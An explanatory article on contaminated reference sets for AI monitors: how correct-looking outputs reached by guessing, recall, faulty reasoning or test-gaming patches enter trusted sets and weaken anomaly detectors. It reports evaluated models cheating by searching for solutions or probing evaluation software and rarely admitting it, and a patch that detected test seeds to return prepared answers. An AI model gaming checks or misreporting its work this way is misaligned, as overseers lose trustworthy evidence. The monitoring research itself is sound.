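# Contaminated reference sets: training AI monitors on outputs that only look correct

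## How a monitor learns from a reference set

An AI monitor scores an AI model's outputs, or the numbers inside the model as it works, and flags some cases for review. Some monitors look for one known kind of misconduct. Others learn what ordinary behaviour looks like from a reference set of accepted examples, and flag a new case when it differs too much from them. In mathematics and programming, the easy way to choose these examples is a correctness check, which keeps an output if its final answer matches the answer key or if the program passes its tests. But a right answer can also come from a guess, a memorised solution or faulty reasoning. Such an output, called a bad case, passes the check and enters the reference set as an example of normal work, even though the monitor is partly meant to catch it. The contamination rate, written ε, is the share of the reference set that consists of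 bad cases.

How an answer was reached matters when an overseer treats that answer as evidence about the next one. A program that passes by recognising the test inputs will fail on a customer's inputs, and someone who guesses correctly will eventually guess wrong. For a single finished answer, the method may seem unimportant, since a correct sum is correct however somebody got it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered the problem in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis sometimes tried a forbidden route, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the evaluation software. The string is the same whichever route the model took. When asked, the models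 described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI relied on an automated reader of transcripts and manual review, and treats its counts as lower bounds. If neither the answer nor the model's own account reliably shows how the model worked, an obvious next step is to examine its internal computation.

### Normal reasons and trusted examples

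The idea of flagging outputs by how they were produced goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In its example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. A thief who swaps in a fake or tampers with the cameras can produce the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that a model produced for an unusual reason, compared with the reasons behind its outputs on a reference set. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model can process an innocuous input abnormally or a strange input normally.

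Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) describes a detector that is given a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a stream of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector gets no labelled anomalies to learn from. There is also no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, so researchers work from examples where intuition is fairly clear.

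The monitor depends on a reference set that can be trusted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the task with an image classifier that may answer "airplane" because it sees an airplane, or because it sees a checkerboard pattern that an attacker taught it to associate with that answer. In such experiments, the researchers know which images carry the pattern and can leave them out of the trusted set. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which samples to leave out. Checking that an output is correct doesn't show which mechanism produced it. The paper acknowledges that its method needs samples whose underlying mechanisms can be trusted as well as their outputs, and that such samples may be hard to find.

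ARC's proposal allows for some contamination in the reference set. It treats a behaviour as the sum of many separate reasons, each responsible for some share of the training cases, and calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if together they explain at least 1−ε of the behaviour. A new output passes only if every plausibly good set explains it. This rule is deliberately cautious, so it can flag good outputs. With ε at 7%, a plausibly good set can omit a sound method that accounts for only 5% of the training cases, and the monitor then flags outputs that rely on that method, just as it would flag tampering. Setting ε too low is worse, because a bad reason whose share exceeds ε belongs to every plausibly good set, and outputs that arise from it pass. The rule therefore requires someone to know roughly how contaminated the reference set is.

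### From accepted examples to an alarm

Practical monitors differ a good deal in their details, but building one usually takes four steps.

The builder first adds examples that pass the correctness check to the reference set, then extracts their features, the numbers the monitor uses to compare outputs. These are often activations, the values inside the neural network as it processes an input. For the standard detectors in their comparison, Keenan and colleagues took activations from eight layers of a small language model. For their own method, they instead made many small random changes to the model's weights and recorded how its loss (its error score) on each output changed.

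The builder then fits a description of normal outputs. Often the builder computes the centre and spread of the reference features and scores each new output by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the centre measured in units of the data's spread in each direction. The builder can instead train a classifier on accepted and rejected outputs. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* combine many kinds of feature with many scoring rules. Finally, the builder sets the alarm threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an output. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it to flag a fixed share of the trusted set, such as 5%.

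The correctness check examines only the output, so bad cases enter the reference set at the first step, and no later step has a built-in way to remove them. They don't change the activations for other outputs, but if the builder uses the reference set to choose layers or rescale features, those choices will partly reflect the bad cases. The fitted centre moves towards the bad cases by ε times the gap between their average and the average of the good ones. A classifier is trained on the bad cases with the label "good". If bad cases score high, they also raise the threshold, because the builder sets it from the top of the ranked scores.

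*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of mathematical and engineering solutions, includes a response whose flawed derivation happens to give the correct answer, 4π. A judge that checks only the final answer accepts it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists memorisation, spurious correlation and errors that cancel out among the ways to reach a right answer, and notes that accuracy on final answers cannot distinguish them from sound reasoning. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on patient records, an agent can give the correct verdict after skipping the verification the case depends on, so the benchmark scores the logged investigation separately from the verdict.

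Whether a checker errs by accepting a right answer with flawed reasoning depends on what its designer wanted it to check. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. The checker therefore made no false acceptances if the target is the final answer, but Gupta and Joshi point out that if the target is valid reasoning, every right answer it accepted with flawed steps is a false acceptance. A checker that accepts no wrong answers can still add many solutions with flawed reasoning to a reference set.

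Letting a language model read the whole solution does not automatically solve the problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), seven monitors read chains of reasoning about physics problems, together with a certificate stating the correct answer. When the experimenters replaced the true certificate with the chain's own wrong conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged, the flagging rate fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below its level when the monitors saw no answer. Apparently, monitors that are given an answer rely heavily on comparing it with the chain's conclusion. The written reasoning may also leave out whatever actually drove the answer, as *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns.

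### A thousand accepted outputs

A reference set of 1,000 accepted outputs might contain 930 good cases, produced by sound work, and 70 bad ones, so that ε is 7%. This figure is realistic for code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined records of a coding agent's work that a public training set had kept because the resulting patch passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches beside the reference fix, and a reviewing model classified 60 of them, or 6.9%, as wrong. Other ways of combining the model reviews give between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labelled any of the cases. Rajan checked only for wrong behaviour, so the count would leave out a correct patch that the agent had recalled from memory.

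The contamination rate is not a property of the checker alone. Let s be the share of all attempts that come from sound work, b the share of those that the check accepts, and a the share of unsound attempts that it accepts. Then

ε = a(1−s) / [a(1−s) + bs].

Suppose a model makes 1,500 attempts, 1,000 of them sound. A check that accepts 93% of sound attempts and 14% of unsound ones will accept 930 sound attempts and 70 unsound ones, as in the example above. If the tasks are harder and only 500 of the 1,500 attempts are sound, a check with the same error rates will accept 465 sound attempts and 140 unsound ones, and contamination rises from 7% to 23%. A builder who tested the check only on easy problems would not see this increase.

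### Random mixture, replacement and recurring errors

Seventy bad cases can sit among a thousand outputs in quite different patterns, and the pattern decides which repairs have a chance. Statisticians usually start from a random mixture, which they trace to Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a paper from 1964. If P is the distribution of good cases and Q that of bad ones, each example in the reference set is an independent draw from

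(1−ε)P + εQ.

At ε = 7%, a set of 1,000 cases then contains about 70 bad ones, give or take eight. Q can be any distribution, but it cannot be chosen based on which good cases were drawn. Contamination in this model also only adds points, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains.

Replacement by an adversary is harsher. In the version that *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) sets out, all the samples first come from the good distribution. The adversary then inspects them and changes a share ε however it likes. It could remove the 70 outputs that show a rare but legitimate method and replace them with 70 bad ones chosen to do the most damage. An estimate that stays accurate under this attack will stay accurate under any other arrangement of 70 bad cases. The share ε at which an estimate fails altogether is called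 its breakdown point, and it depends on the estimator.

Errors in a reference set can recur on the same tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied short Python exercises and found that when a weak test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time. These wrong acceptances also cluster on certain tasks, and an audit of each task before training predicted where they would later fall, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The closest statistical model is probably the "oblivious" contamination in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), where corrupted points may depend on one another but not on the good points actually drawn.

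Suppose the 1,000 outputs are ten accepted solutions to each of 100 tasks. If bad solutions are mixed in at random, the average task has 0.7 of them, and nearly every task with a bad solution also has sound ones. If errors recur, seven tasks might have ten bad solutions each and the other 93 none. The monitor would then never see a sound solution to those seven tasks. Collecting ten times as many solutions to the same tasks would not help, because the new solutions would repeat the same mistakes.

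Training experiments give some reason to take the pattern of errors seriously. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a checking error random if, given whether the output is truly correct, it does not depend on the question or the output, and systematic if it does. They trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. A checker that rewarded any output containing the word "python" drove true performance almost to zero, while one that rewarded "Certainly" left it on a plateau, and the initial error rate did not predict which would happen. The result does not apply directly to a monitor fitted once to a fixed set, which cannot get progressively worse in this way. But a single number, ε, still seems to leave out much of what matters.

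Honest guessing comes closest to the random mixture. If a model picks blindly among four options, the check accepts a random quarter of its picks on average. The match is still only approximate, because models presumably guess more on hard questions, so lucky guesses will cluster there. Recall produces recurring errors, since a model has memorised particular tasks and not others. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, cites a finding that models can name up to 76% of the faulty files from the text of a bug report alone, which suggests they may have seen those projects before. Weak tests also produce recurring errors, for the reason Zhang gives.

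None of these causes requires an adversary. The replacement model is useful as a worst case, and for AI models that actively try to pass the check. One of the wrong patches Rajan found detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Even an AI model that does this can only add bad cases to the set, not delete good ones that came from others.

### False alarms, detections and AUROC

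Suppose a monitor scores the thousand outputs and an all-knowing referee marks which are which.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cases | 47 | 883 | 930 |
| Bad cases | 42 | 28 | 70 |

The false alarm rate, α, is the share of good cases that the monitor flags, here 47 of 930, or about 5%. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, here 42 of 70, or 60%. Reviewers would receive the 89 flagged outputs, slightly fewer than half of them bad. An overseer without the referee cannot fill in this table, because all thousand outputs passed the correctness check and so all 89 flags look like false alarms.

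Both rates change with the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be computed without choosing a threshold. Pairing each bad case with each good case gives 65,100 pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the bad case has the higher score, with each tie counted as half. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every bad case above every good case gets 1.

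The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold in use. One monitor might score all 70 bad cases above 744 of the good cases and below the other 186. Its AUROC is 0.8, but at a 5% false alarm rate it catches no bad cases, because the 47 highest-scoring outputs are all good. Another monitor might score 56 bad cases above every good case and the other 14 below every good case. Its AUROC is also 0.8, but it catches those 56 bad cases at the same false alarm rate.

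## Correct answers reached by guessing, recall or faulty reasoning

A lucky guess is the simplest kind of bad case, and its effect on a reference set is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions, guesses on the rest, and guesses correctly with probability g. If the correctness check accepts every sound answer, the earlier formula for the contamination rate becomes

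ε = (1−p)g / [p + (1−p)g].

On a test with four choices per question, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.25. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that can solve 80% and guesses the rest will give 800 sound answers and about 50 lucky ones, so ε, the share of accepted answers that are lucky, is about 6%. If it can solve only half, the check accepts 500 sound answers and 125 lucky ones, and ε is 20%. If it can solve 20%, the check accepts 200 sound answers and 200 lucky ones, so half the reference set is guesses. A set with 70 bad cases in 1,000 would come from a model that can solve about 77% of such questions.

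Open-answer questions seem to remove the problem of lucky guesses. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Even if a model can solve only 20% of the problems and guesses once on each of the others, ε is about 0.4%.

But builders often sample many attempts and keep one correct solution per question. The chance that at least one of 64 independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6.2%. A thousand questions then yield 200 sound solutions and about 50 lucky guesses, so ε rises to about 20%. With 256 attempts, ε is nearly half. It rises because keeping one solution per question gives a single hit in 64 the same weight as a solution that the model finds every time. If the builder kept every correct attempt instead, the solvable questions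 would supply 12,800 solutions and the guesses about 51, and ε would return to 0.4%. The increase also depends on the guesses being different, since repeating the same wrong number 64 times doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, an early Google model for quantitative problems. One version of Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem in MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and found the right answer at least once for 84.5% of the problems. The researchers inspected correct answers to problems where only one attempt was right, and estimated that 30% of them relied on unsound reasoning. The rate was much lower when the model gave just one answer.

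### What people found when they read the solutions

For that lower figure, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the model's reasoning by hand on 100 MATH problems, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The 8% average weights each level by how often the model was right, so the easier problems count the most. The 30% is also rough, because six unsound solutions out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

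The guessing formula predicts a rise with difficulty, because p falls as problems get harder. But harder problems also give a model more places to make a mistake, so the rise doesn't show that guessing is the cause.

Later models produced the same pattern. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested open Llama and Qwen models on MATH, AIME and olympiad problems. Human annotators checked each step of the solutions with correct final answers. They marked a solution as unsound if it skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but they could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. For the largest Qwen model, the share of correct answers with unsound solutions rose with problem difficulty. Size alone did not help much. On AIME problems, this share was higher for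 a 70-billion-parameter general-purpose Llama model than for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

In one solution, Llama gave the correct answer without working it out. The problem was to find a ratio of two large sums over pairs of subsets. Llama wrote seven steps with headings, saying that one can count the pairs, derive a formula and simplify it. It did none of this before giving the answer, 245.

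Sampling more attempts did not close the gap between the automatic score and the human-checked score, even when a separate reward model picked the best attempt. When a problem counted as solved if any attempt reached the right answer, a substantially higher share of the solved problems had unsound reasoning, as would be expected because more guesses give more chances to be right by luck.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws in more detail, identifying six kinds. They took 170 problems from four benchmarks and four solutions to each from a small model they had trained with rewards only for correct final answers. An AI model proposed a list of flaws, and four annotators then checked each solution and revised the list.

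| Flaw | What happens in the solution | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | It divides by x, for example, without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number, as when crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | It tests a few cases and asserts the rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | After confused or invalid steps, the right expression appears without a derivation | 21 |
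| Unverified assumptions | It assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, say, and the assumption happens to fit | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |

In a comparison of human and AI labels, people judged 152 (38%) of this model's 403 correct answers unsound. Mang and colleagues also pooled these answers with those of a second version of the model, trained to show sound work. In the pooled set, the rate was 14% on MATH problems, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on olympiad problems. The rate was generally higher on harder problems, but difficulty doesn't explain all of the variation, since AMC is easier than AIME and had a slightly higher rate.

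They tested the leading models of 2025 on a much more unusual sample of 32 questions, which the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never through sound work. Each leading model answered every question once. Among the correct answers, annotators found unsound work in 4 of 29 from GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%).

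A weak model can reach the right answer to every one of these questions by an unsound method. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary questions, so the 48% is not an estimate of o4-mini's general contamination rate. The test does show that stronger models sometimes use such methods too. On one geometry question, all of them overlooked the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions so brief that they were hard to judge, which may have raised its count.

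### Recall or a good guess?

Miracle Steps look like recall because the right answer appears suddenly after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems where its solutions had other flaws. Mang and colleagues infer that the model had probably memorised some answers during training, though they acknowledge the evidence is only correlational.

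Blind guessing cannot explain these results, because 64 different numbers drawn from a thousand would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Informed guessing is harder to rule out. If a model can narrow an answer down to about 190 plausible values, its 64 candidates will include the right one a third of the time. With 77 plausible values, that rises to 83%.

Mang and colleagues reply that such heuristics should do worse on olympiad problems, where answers can be formulas, intervals or functions, but the model did about as well there. Even when many answers are possible, though, few may be plausible. For example, 2n−2, an answer in their sample, is a plausible guess for a question about n objects.

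The model's candidate answers seem to reflect estimation at least as much as memory. In one AIME problem, the task is to count the whole numbers up to 2024 that have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates include 1012, 506, 1350, 675 and 404, which are all within one of a simple fraction of 2024. The correct answer is also within one of such a fraction, two fifths. A model that had worked out roughly what kind of fraction to expect could produce this list without having seen the answer.

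The difference between 83% and 63% may also depend on only a few cases. The annotators found only 21 solutions with Miracle Steps, so if the test used the same problems, 20 percentage points would be about four problems. The comparison leaves out problems that the model solved soundly, so it is hard to tell whether ready access to an answer is associated with unsound work or just with easier questions.

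Problems published after a model's training ended offer a cleaner test, because the model cannot have memorised them. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compares AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 with the 30 from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended. When its reasoning never reached a finished solution, the model still gave the right answer in 6.6% of cases on the old problems, but in none of the 19 cases on the new ones. The paper treats the 6.6% as probable memorisation, but even if the true rate on the new problems were also 6.6%, 19 cases would produce no right answers about 27% of the time by chance.

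Scores collected in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) are more suggestive. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model released between the 2024 and 2025 exams, scored 15.6% on the first and 6.6% on the second. A version trained further with reinforcement learning fell from 26.7% to 6.7%, while one tuned to follow instructions fell only from 12.2% to 9.2%. If the 2025 exam were simply harder, one would expect the three scores to fall by more similar amounts. Still, each exam has only 30 problems, and the steepest fall is equivalent to a drop from eight correct answers to two.

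Recall probably depends a good deal on the model and its training data. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages in Minerva's training data for the 100 problems it solved most consistently and found none of them. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems it had solved, and it did not do clearly better on the originals.

Editing or paraphrasing a question can help separate recall from reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic for models that answer correctly before writing any reasoning. If a small edit changes the question's meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while a model that recalls may repeat the old one. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the model that reasons should give the same answer, but the model that recalls may get it wrong. A correct answer with no written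 reasoning is not necessarily recalled, because the model may have worked it out internally.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) applies a related test to the written solution itself. It turns the solution's arithmetic into a small program, changes one number in the question and runs the program again. If a solution multiplies nine eggs by a price of $2, raising the price to $5 should give $45. The test covered 1,500 solutions to grade-school problems by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model. Programs from solutions with correct answers gave the right answer to the changed question 77.9% of the time, against 7.2% for programs from solutions with wrong answers. The written method therefore carried over to a new question for at least three quarters of the correct answers. The other 22% are not all faulty, because the extraction can misread sound work, for example when the model writes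 an equation and then takes it back.

### Newer models

Newer models still give right answers for bad reasons, at least on hard questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from olympiad-level sets and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. A panel of AI judges checked for shortcuts, where a solution uses a guess, a search or a remembered formula in place of the step that the question was meant to test. The panel found shortcuts in 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% from Kimi K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from the much older GPT-4.1.

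For mathematics alone, three strong models answered 52.8% of a hard set correctly, but only 41.8% correctly without a shortcut. A reference set built from their correct answers would therefore have an ε of about 21%. Shortcuts were again much more common on harder problems. The judges found them in 0.5% of all solutions, right or wrong, to easy mathematics problems, 38.3% at olympiad level and 41.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

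The guessing formula treats p and g as independent, but the same experiments suggest they may not be. Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they were stuck, but only 7% of GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to the right answer. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, solutions with shortcuts were right more often than solutions without them. A better model guesses on fewer questions, but its guesses are also more often right, so its reference set may not be much cleaner.

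Ren and colleagues also asked the three strong models to state their planned derivation first, mark which steps they had guessed, and abstain if they could not give a rigorous solution. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. Most of the lost correct answers had apparently depended on shortcuts.

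Ren and colleagues compared their panel of AI judges with specialists with doctorates, who labelled 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the specialists confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The researchers conclude that their reported shortcut rates are lower bounds, but this is doubtful for models that take few shortcuts. With these error rates, false flags would outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions actually contain shortcuts. The labelled sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so false flags are probably rarer in ordinary use, though nobody has measured by how much.

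Some other AI judges are too strict, and some are too lenient. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for their six flaws in 859 correct solutions, and it flagged 45% of them, while people flagged 35%. It caught nearly all the cases that people had found, but about a quarter of its flags were on solutions that people had accepted. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of 720 solutions while keeping the final answers right, and three AI judges accepted the altered solutions at almost the same rate as the originals. When only the final number was changed, the three judges' acceptance rates fell to 18%, 34% and 71%.

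The defect counts in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) come from a jury of several AI models and are best treated as approximate. On the 2026 AIME, the jury found an average of 0.99 defects in each of nemotron-3-super's solutions with correct answers, including 0.17 that were fatal to the argument. Since one solution can contain several fatal defects, at most 17% of these solutions had any. Solutions with wrong answers had an average of 2.31 fatal defects.

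### Which flaws make a bad case

The contamination rate of a set of solutions can depend heavily on which flaws count. In the physics experiment of *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found one in 24 of the 154 correct answers, or 16%. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or had made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the false step was a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two, or 1.3% of the correct answers, lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these two answered a question about whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violin is muted. The model argued that the amplitude goes down and answered "down", which is also true of the frequency.

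For a monitor, a sensible test of a solution is whether its method would also work on a slightly different question. Mang and colleagues print two solutions to the same problem, one that fails this test and one that passes. The problem describes a process that reflects a point, shifts it and reflects it again, and asks where the point started, given its position after six rounds. The first solution treats each part of a round as a whole round, so it undoes two rounds instead of six. It still gets the right answer, because any even number of rounds returns the point to its starting place. The second solution proves this fact and uses it correctly, but writes a wrong coordinate in an optional check at the end. Both count as unsound under the six categories, but only the first is a bad case for a monitor's purposes, because its method would fail for a process that did not repeat every two rounds.

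Errors that don't affect the answer, like the wrong coordinate, are easy to exclude in principle, but researchers don't always exclude them. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore such errors. Yet one of their printed examples of an unsound solution gives a number as 3.32 when it is about 3.85, and the question needs only the whole part, which is 3 either way.

The choice of which flaws to count greatly affects the 38% contamination rate that people found for Mang and colleagues' small model. The table lists 131 flaws. Removing the 15 errors that could not affect the answer and the 34 neglected preconditions, which are often lapses of rigour in an otherwise good method, leaves 82. If the proportions hold for all the model's unsound answers, the rate falls to about 24%. Counting only numerical coincidences and Miracle Steps would lower it to about 12%.

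A shortcut can also be sound. Ren and colleagues describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimates their size from the sixth root of the product, tests nearby numbers and multiplies candidates until one set fits. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so finding the six primes proves that the answer is right, and the method would work equally well on another product. Their golden ratio example is a better case of faulty reasoning. The solution lists the first few terms of a sequence, guesses a formula involving the golden ratio and checks it against those terms. Looking for false steps would not separate the two kinds of solution. When Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker on correct answers, it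 passed 15% of the solutions with shortcuts and flagged 53% of those without.

Omitted steps are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues count skipping essential work as a flaw, whereas *The Answer Is Not the Argument* does not count a missing justification as a false step. Either choice will misclassify some solutions, because a model that writes nothing between the question and the answer may have recalled the answer, guessed it or calculated it internally. For a monitor that reads activations, the relevant difference is in what the model computed, which often cannot be determined from the written solution.

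## Wrong programs that pass their tests

Programs look easier to check than mathematical solutions, because a computer can run them. A unit test calls part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tasks in the data sets used to train coding agents often come from real software projects. The agent receives the project's code and an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature), then submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the original code, and others check that existing features still work.

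Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that a task needs to meet only two conditions to enter such a data set. Its tests must fail on the unrepaired code and succeed once the developers' own patch, called the reference fix, is in place. At least one correct patch can therefore pass, but wrong patches may pass too. In one of their examples, from the Python data library pandas, a model's patch passed every test even though it ignored one of a function's options.

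A wrong program can pass any finite set of tests. Suppose a program gives wrong results on a share q of all inputs, and each of n tests uses a random input. The program then passes all the tests with probability (1−q)ⁿ. If q is 5%, it passes three tests 86% of the time, but passes 105 tests only 0.5% of the time. Real tests can do better than random ones because developers deliberately test the edge cases they know about. They can also do worse, because a case that developers overlook may be missing from all their tests, however many they write.

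*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes its tests and "correct" only if it does what the software requires. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the correctness of a passing patch as a hypothesis. It cites a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, and found 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing.

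### Running accepted patches beside the reference fix

The 6.9% contamination rate behind the example of 70 bad cases in 1,000 comes from Rajan's audit of SWE-smith, a public training set whose creators put bugs into working code. The reference fix for each task undoes the change that introduced the bug. Rajan recovered 3,973 accepted patches, of which 280 matched the reference fix. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 projects. For each task, an AI model wrote a script that ran the changed code on several inputs and marked the inputs that the issue described. Rajan ran the script on the reference fix and the accepted patch, and got a usable comparison for 873 patches.

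| Result of the comparison | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour on every input tried | 343 | 39.3% |
| Different, but only on inputs the issue does not describe | 361 | 41.4% |
| Different on a described case, judged harmless | 91 | 10.4% |
| Different on a described case, unclear | 18 | 2.1% |
| Different on a described case, judged wrong | 60 | 6.9% |

The last three rows add up to 169 patches, or 19.4%. But a patch can differ from the reference fix without being wrong, for example by returning the same items in another order, formatting a message differently or drawing different random numbers. In 15 of the harmless cases, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A reviewing model therefore read the issue, both patches and the results, and judged about a third of the 169 to be wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports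 a similar proportion from an earlier project, PatchDiff, where reviewers could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined.

The reviewing models came from the same family as the model that wrote the scripts. The second reviewing model, which had no access to the first one's verdicts, labeled 56 of the 60 patches that the first had labeled wrong as wrong too, along with another 32.

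The 6.9% also depends on which patches Rajan examined. Nobody reviewed the 361 patches that differed only on other inputs, and some of them presumably break things the issue doesn't mention. But the 873 exclude patches that match the reference fix, and counting those would lower the rate to about 6.4%. Rajan later searched the remaining patches with a somewhat different procedure, which brought the total to 324 wrong patches among 5,016 accepted records, or 6.5%.

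Two other training sets had lower rates. In R2E-Gym, 81 of 485 patches (16.7%) differed on a described case, and the reviewing model judged 26 of them (5.4% of the 485) wrong. One made a website's cookie valid on every subdomain, which the relevant setting is meant to prevent. In Open-SWE-Traces, which Nvidia released in October 2026, a stricter review found 9 wrong patches among 384, or 2.3%. Another eight patches failed only one of two screening reviews and were not reviewed further. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

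### Tasks that can accept a wrong patch

Rajan also measured how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass, by having AI models try to write patches that would pass without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 11 of 49 SWE-bench tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs. The figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs described in the issue.

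These figures are shares of tasks, not of accepted patches, so they don't give the contamination rate, ε. Suppose a reference set has ten accepted patches for each of 100 tasks, and 22 of the tasks have tests that can accept a wrong patch. Then ε could be anywhere from zero, if the agent wrote only correct patches, to 22%, if it wrote only wrong patches for those 22 tasks. For R2E-Gym, Rajan estimated that 2 to 4 of 16 tasks (13% to 25%) had tests that could accept a wrong patch, and that 5.4% of the accepted patches were wrong.

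The share of tasks with at least one success also rises with the number of attempts. Across its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded at least once on 35 of the 49 tasks, or 71%. Running an ordinary agent more times does not necessarily change ε.

### Higher rates in other audits

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a much higher contamination rate in SWE-Gym, another training set. They collected 1,854 distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model that attempted each task eight times. They judged 26.1% of the patches wrong and could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. Unlike in mathematics, passing patches were not much more likely to be correct on easy problems. The share of wrong patches was between 19% and 36% however often the model passed the task.

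They counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it had broken something. The original code and the reference fix had to give the same result on the script's input, and the patch had to give a different one. This rule leaves out patches that break nothing but solve only part of the issue. Rajan's review, by contrast, covered only cases that the issue described. Each audit therefore misses many errors that the other would count, and both rates are probably too low in this respect.

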